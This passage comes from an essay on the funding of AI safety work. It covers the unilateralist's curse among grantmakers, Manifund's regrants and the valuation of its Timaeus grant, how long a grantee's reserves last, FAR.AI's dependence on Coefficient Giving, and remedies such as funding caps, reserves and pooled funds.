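In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each funder's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A funder who backs every project with an estimate above zero will back one whose true value is −1 about 16% of the time and one whose true value is +1 about 84% of the time.

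Funders can reduce the problem by setting a higher bar for what they fund. If every funder knows how many others there are, the best rule is to back only projects with an estimate above 0.54 when there are two funders, and above 1 when there are four. The table shows the chance that at least one funder pays.

| Funders | Harmful project, ordinary bar | Good project, ordinary bar | Harmful project, raised bar | Good project, raised bar |
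|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% | 12% | 90% |
| 4 | 50% | 99.9% | 9% | 94% |

At the ordinary bar, a second funder adds 13 percentage points to both the good project's and the harmful project's chances of being funded. That is worthwhile if good proposals outnumber harmful ones, unless the harmful ones do far more damage than the good ones do good. Going from two funders to four adds less than 3 points for the good project and 21 for the harmful one. At the raised bar, four funders are more likely than one to fund the good project and less likely to fund the harmful one.

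Real funders' errors tend to be correlated. This makes the unilateralist's curse milder, but it also means that a second funder corrects fewer of the first one's mistakes. Critics of Lewars therefore can't fully maintain both of their main objections, because new funders who all thought like Coefficient wouldn't back many harmful projects that Coefficient had turned down.

Funders could also learn from one another's refusals. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that a funder's choice only matters when everybody else has said no, so a sensible funder should ask why they did. But if everybody becomes more cautious for this reason, the others' refusals mean less, so each funder acts on a favourable impression only some of the time. With fifteen funders who are each right 75% of the time, each would act on about 15% of their favourable impressions. A harmful project would then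 go ahead a little over 40% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their impressions and about 2% if they decided by majority vote.

However, voting would stop most projects that only one funder believes in, and SFF designed the S-process to support exactly those. Requiring everybody to agree would be even worse. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same curse in reverse, and in their model at least one of four funders would wrongly block the good project half of the time.

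Lewars notes that none of the paper's remedies is to hand the decision to one person. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas do describe something close to this, showing that the group could escape the curse by letting its tallest member decide. They don't recommend it, because nobody would correct the tallest member's errors and few people would accept the rule. A field with one dominant funder is in a similar position, except that wealth rather than height determines who decides. The 2017 OpenAI grant, which critics regard as the most harmful in the field's history, came from such a funder.

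*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on how people behave when they can act alone, with 1,518 participants including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants usually acted too readily, as the theory predicts. But they also disliked being solely to blame for a bad outcome, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A handful of large funders would probably be in that situation, unlike fifty small ones. Fear of blame can also make people turn down good projects.

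The historical evidence for the curse is weaker than the mathematics. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. On balance, the argument is a reason against having dozens of large funders who never speak to one another, but only a weak one against having three or four who compare notes.

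### What Manifund's regrants show

Regranting is a cheaper way to add decision-makers, because the regrantors keep their other jobs. Manifund argues that the first $100,000 many people grant will be better spent than the last $100,000 a professional grants. Its best evidence is the $143,000 that its regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023.

Manifund calculates what the $143,000 would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, most of it from SFF. It later merged into Resolution, which then received a grant from Coefficient. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of that grant, or $32 million, though about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The $32 million is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting altogether.

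The $7.6 million estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Only $108 million of Resolution's grant is firm, and counting only that amount lowers the value of the stake to $5.15 million, just under the whole regranting budget. The estimate also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' shares as later investors buy in. If donors had bought a fifth of the organisation in each of the three following years, the $7.6 million would fall to $3.9 million. Crediting Timaeus with half of the grant would instead raise it to $19 million.

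A more basic problem is that the price comes from a single buyer. When a startup's value rises, many investors have bet their own money on it and will lose it if they are wrong. Resolution's $160 million reflects the judgement of one funder, Coefficient, which won't lose anything comparable if the research fails. If Coefficient has overrated Resolution, it has also inflated the regrant's score.

The method therefore rewards agreement with Coefficient. A regrantor who backed an equally good project that Coefficient disliked would score nothing, although finding such projects is the main reason to want regrantors. The score also rises with Coefficient's budget. Coefficient's giving to AI safety has grown from about $46 million in 2023 to an expected $1 billion in 2026, or about 22 times. Much of that money went to new organisations, so a typical grantee's income has grown by less, but this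 growth must still explain a fair part of the 53-times figure.

The later funders weren't fully independent of the regrantors either. According to Manifund, public comments by two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. That is a benefit of the regrant, but it means SFF's support can't count as separate confirmation that the regrantors were right.

This isn't fully circular, because Coefficient had already given Timaeus two smaller grants in 2025, so its staff had seen the work before they backed the merger. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, says the early money let the group start months sooner. That is believable, but it is a much smaller claim than a 53-fold return. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson fairly describes Manifund's regrantors as Timaeus's first funders, though not its larger ones.

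Some of Manifund's other successes are better evidence because they don't rely on Coefficient's opinion. In October 2023 a regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders such as Macroscopic and Longview and has tested an Anthropic model for signs of welfare. Good Ventures had stopped funding work on digital minds in the meantime, so having a separate source of judgement mattered here. Another regrant, of $190,000, paid for a set of 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge that researchers now use as a standard test.

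Manifund chose these cases as successes. A proper test would cover all of the many regrants it has made since 2023, including those that led nowhere. Manifund publishes every regrant with the regrantor's reasons, so an outsider could run that test, which most funders don't make possible.

Regranting is also tiny. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, and the ambitious version of the 2026 programme would cost $5 million, half a percent of Coefficient's expected AI safety giving. Regranting can help new groups start, but it can't pay for them once they grow, which limits how far it can be the decentralising force Manifund describes. Its most famous grantee has ended up in an organisation that gets all its money from Coefficient.

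### How long a grantee could last

A hypothetical research group spends $4 million a year and has $2 million in reserve. If it loses a funder that supplied 80% of its income, it still gets $800,000 a year from others and has to take the other $3.2 million from savings. That is about $267,000 a month, so the reserve lasts 7.5 months. If the lost funder had supplied only 40%, the gap would be about $133,000 a month and the reserve would last 15 months.

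A sensible director would cut spending, so the second row of the table assumes that the group cuts its spending by a quarter after three months. The third row assumes that the group makes no cuts, but that the donor has gone bankrupt and the group sets aside that donor's part of the reserve in case it has to return it. It also assumes that each donor supplied the same share of the reserve as of the income.

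| | Loses an 80% funder | Loses a 40% funder |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps spending | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| Cuts spending by a quarter after three months | 9.5 months | 35 months |
| Sets aside the donor's part of the reserve | 1.5 months | 9 months |

Cutting costs saves the group that lost a funder covering 40% of its budget, because the remaining donors then cover most of what it spends, but it barely helps the other group. A funder's bankruptcy is far more dangerous to a group than a funder's change of mind, because it reduces both the group's income and its savings.

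Whether 7.5 months is enough depends on how fast other funders move. At the usual pace of Coefficient and SFF, the group might have time for one serious attempt to get funding from each. If Coefficient was the funder that left, most of the others are much smaller.

Spreading income across funders doesn't help when they all cut back together. If AI shares halved and every funder reduced its grants by 26%, the group's reserves would last 23 months, whether it had two funders or ten.

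Apart Research, which trains people from many countries to do AI safety research, was due to run out of funding in June 2025. Its urgent public appeal on Manifund quickly raised $135,000. Four regrantors gave $115,000 of that, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo, nearly three quarters of the total.

### FAR.AI's five funders

A list of funders can make an organisation look more financially secure than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced the commitments that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, had received in 2025. It listed Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. FAR.AI said this diverse funding base would help it stay independent and withstand changes in funding.

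The announcement doesn't give each funder's amount, but the four funders other than Coefficient probably supplied only a small part. SFF recommended less than $1 million for FAR.AI in its 2025 round, and its largest listed grant to anyone that year was $2.0 million. Schmidt Sciences made 27 AI safety grants totaling $10 million, an average of about $370,000. For Coefficient's share to fall below half, the other four would have had to give an average of more than $3.75 million each.

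If each of the other four funders gave $1 million, Coefficient supplied about $26 million, or 87% of the total. If each gave $2 million, its share was 73%. By the Herfindahl measure, five funders with those shares are as concentrated as 1.3 to 1.8 equal funders. FAR.AI may also have had donors it didn't name, which would lower Coefficient's share a little.

CSET, one of the other four, isn't really separate, because it had received almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy when Politico reported on it in 2023. If that was still roughly true in 2025, FAR.AI's CSET money also came largely from Good Ventures, and the 73% becomes 80%. The AI Safety Fund is more independent of Coefficient, but it has ties to the AI companies whose models FAR.AI studies.

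FAR.AI's dependence isn't new. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records $2.16 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach. If Coefficient left, FAR.AI would be better placed than a group like Resolution because it already has relationships with SFF and Schmidt Sciences, while Resolution would have to approach funders it doesn't know. But FAR.AI's existing contacts probably couldn't replace $20 million.

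### Caps, reserves, matches and pooled funds

The simplest remedy is a cap on how much of a grantee's budget one funder may supply. Many grantees already aim for one, but as a general rule it would have reduced the field's funding. Other funders on Manifund's list gave $157 million in 2025. Under a 50% cap, Coefficient could have given at most $157 million, even if all the other money had gone to its grantees, and at least $252 million of its $409 million would have gone unspent. In 2026 the others expect to give $852 million, so a cap would hold back much less, though still at least $148 million.

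Caps work better when they come in gradually. A new organisation often has only one willing funder, and a strict cap would stop it from starting. Resolution plans to raise money from several sources once it has shown results. Coefficient could include a target in such grants, such as getting 30% of income from other sources by the third year. The target would have to be based on where the money originally came from, because otherwise Coefficient money passed on through CSET would count as diversification.

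Reserves protect a grantee even if it has no second donor. For the $4 million group to last 18 months after losing its 80% funder, it would need $4.8 million in savings instead of $2 million. If the whole field saved an extra six months of spending, that would tie up around $900 million at 2026 levels. People who expect transformative AI within a few years would object to leaving that much money idle.

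A promise of notice is cheaper because nobody has to set the money aside in advance. If the large funder guaranteed a final year of payments whenever it decided to leave, the same group would have 19.5 months. Such a promise would be believable from Good Ventures, which has the assets to keep it, but would have been worthless from FTX.

Matching gives grantees a reason to look for other donors, and Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered to match outside donations one to one. To get from 80% dependence to 50% without shrinking, the $4 million group would have to raise another $1.2 million a year from other donors. If the group fell short, Coefficient would have to either withhold its half, damaging a group it thinks is good, or pay anyway, showing donors that its money didn't depend on their donations.

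Pooled funds spread the risk of losing a donor across many grantees, but one team usually decides where all the money goes. They protect against a donor's change of mind only while the donor stays in the pool. Moskovitz might well have left a pool, given his worries about criticism.

| Remedy | Donor goes bankrupt | Donor changes its mind | Grantmaker makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one funder's share | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Helps if the other funders judge for themselves |
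| Reserve | Buys time, unless the estate claims it | Buys time | Helps only existing grantees |
| Promise of notice | Probably worthless | Buys time | Helps only existing grantees |
| Matching | Limits the loss if the other donors are new | Limits the loss if the other donors are new | Helps a little |
| Pooled fund with one team | Spreads the loss | Spreads the loss | No help |
| Several funders with separate staff | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Second opinion, with some risk from the curse |

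Separate funders are the only remedy that does much about mistakes, but also the slowest and most expensive. Lightcone Commons is a cheaper version, in which several donors can use the same applications while relying on different evaluators. At $45 million in 2026, it is still less than a twentieth of Coefficient's size. Small specialist funds may be the easiest place for a new donor to start. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, is launching a Transformative AI Fund for early projects and says this niche needs many more funders and evaluators.
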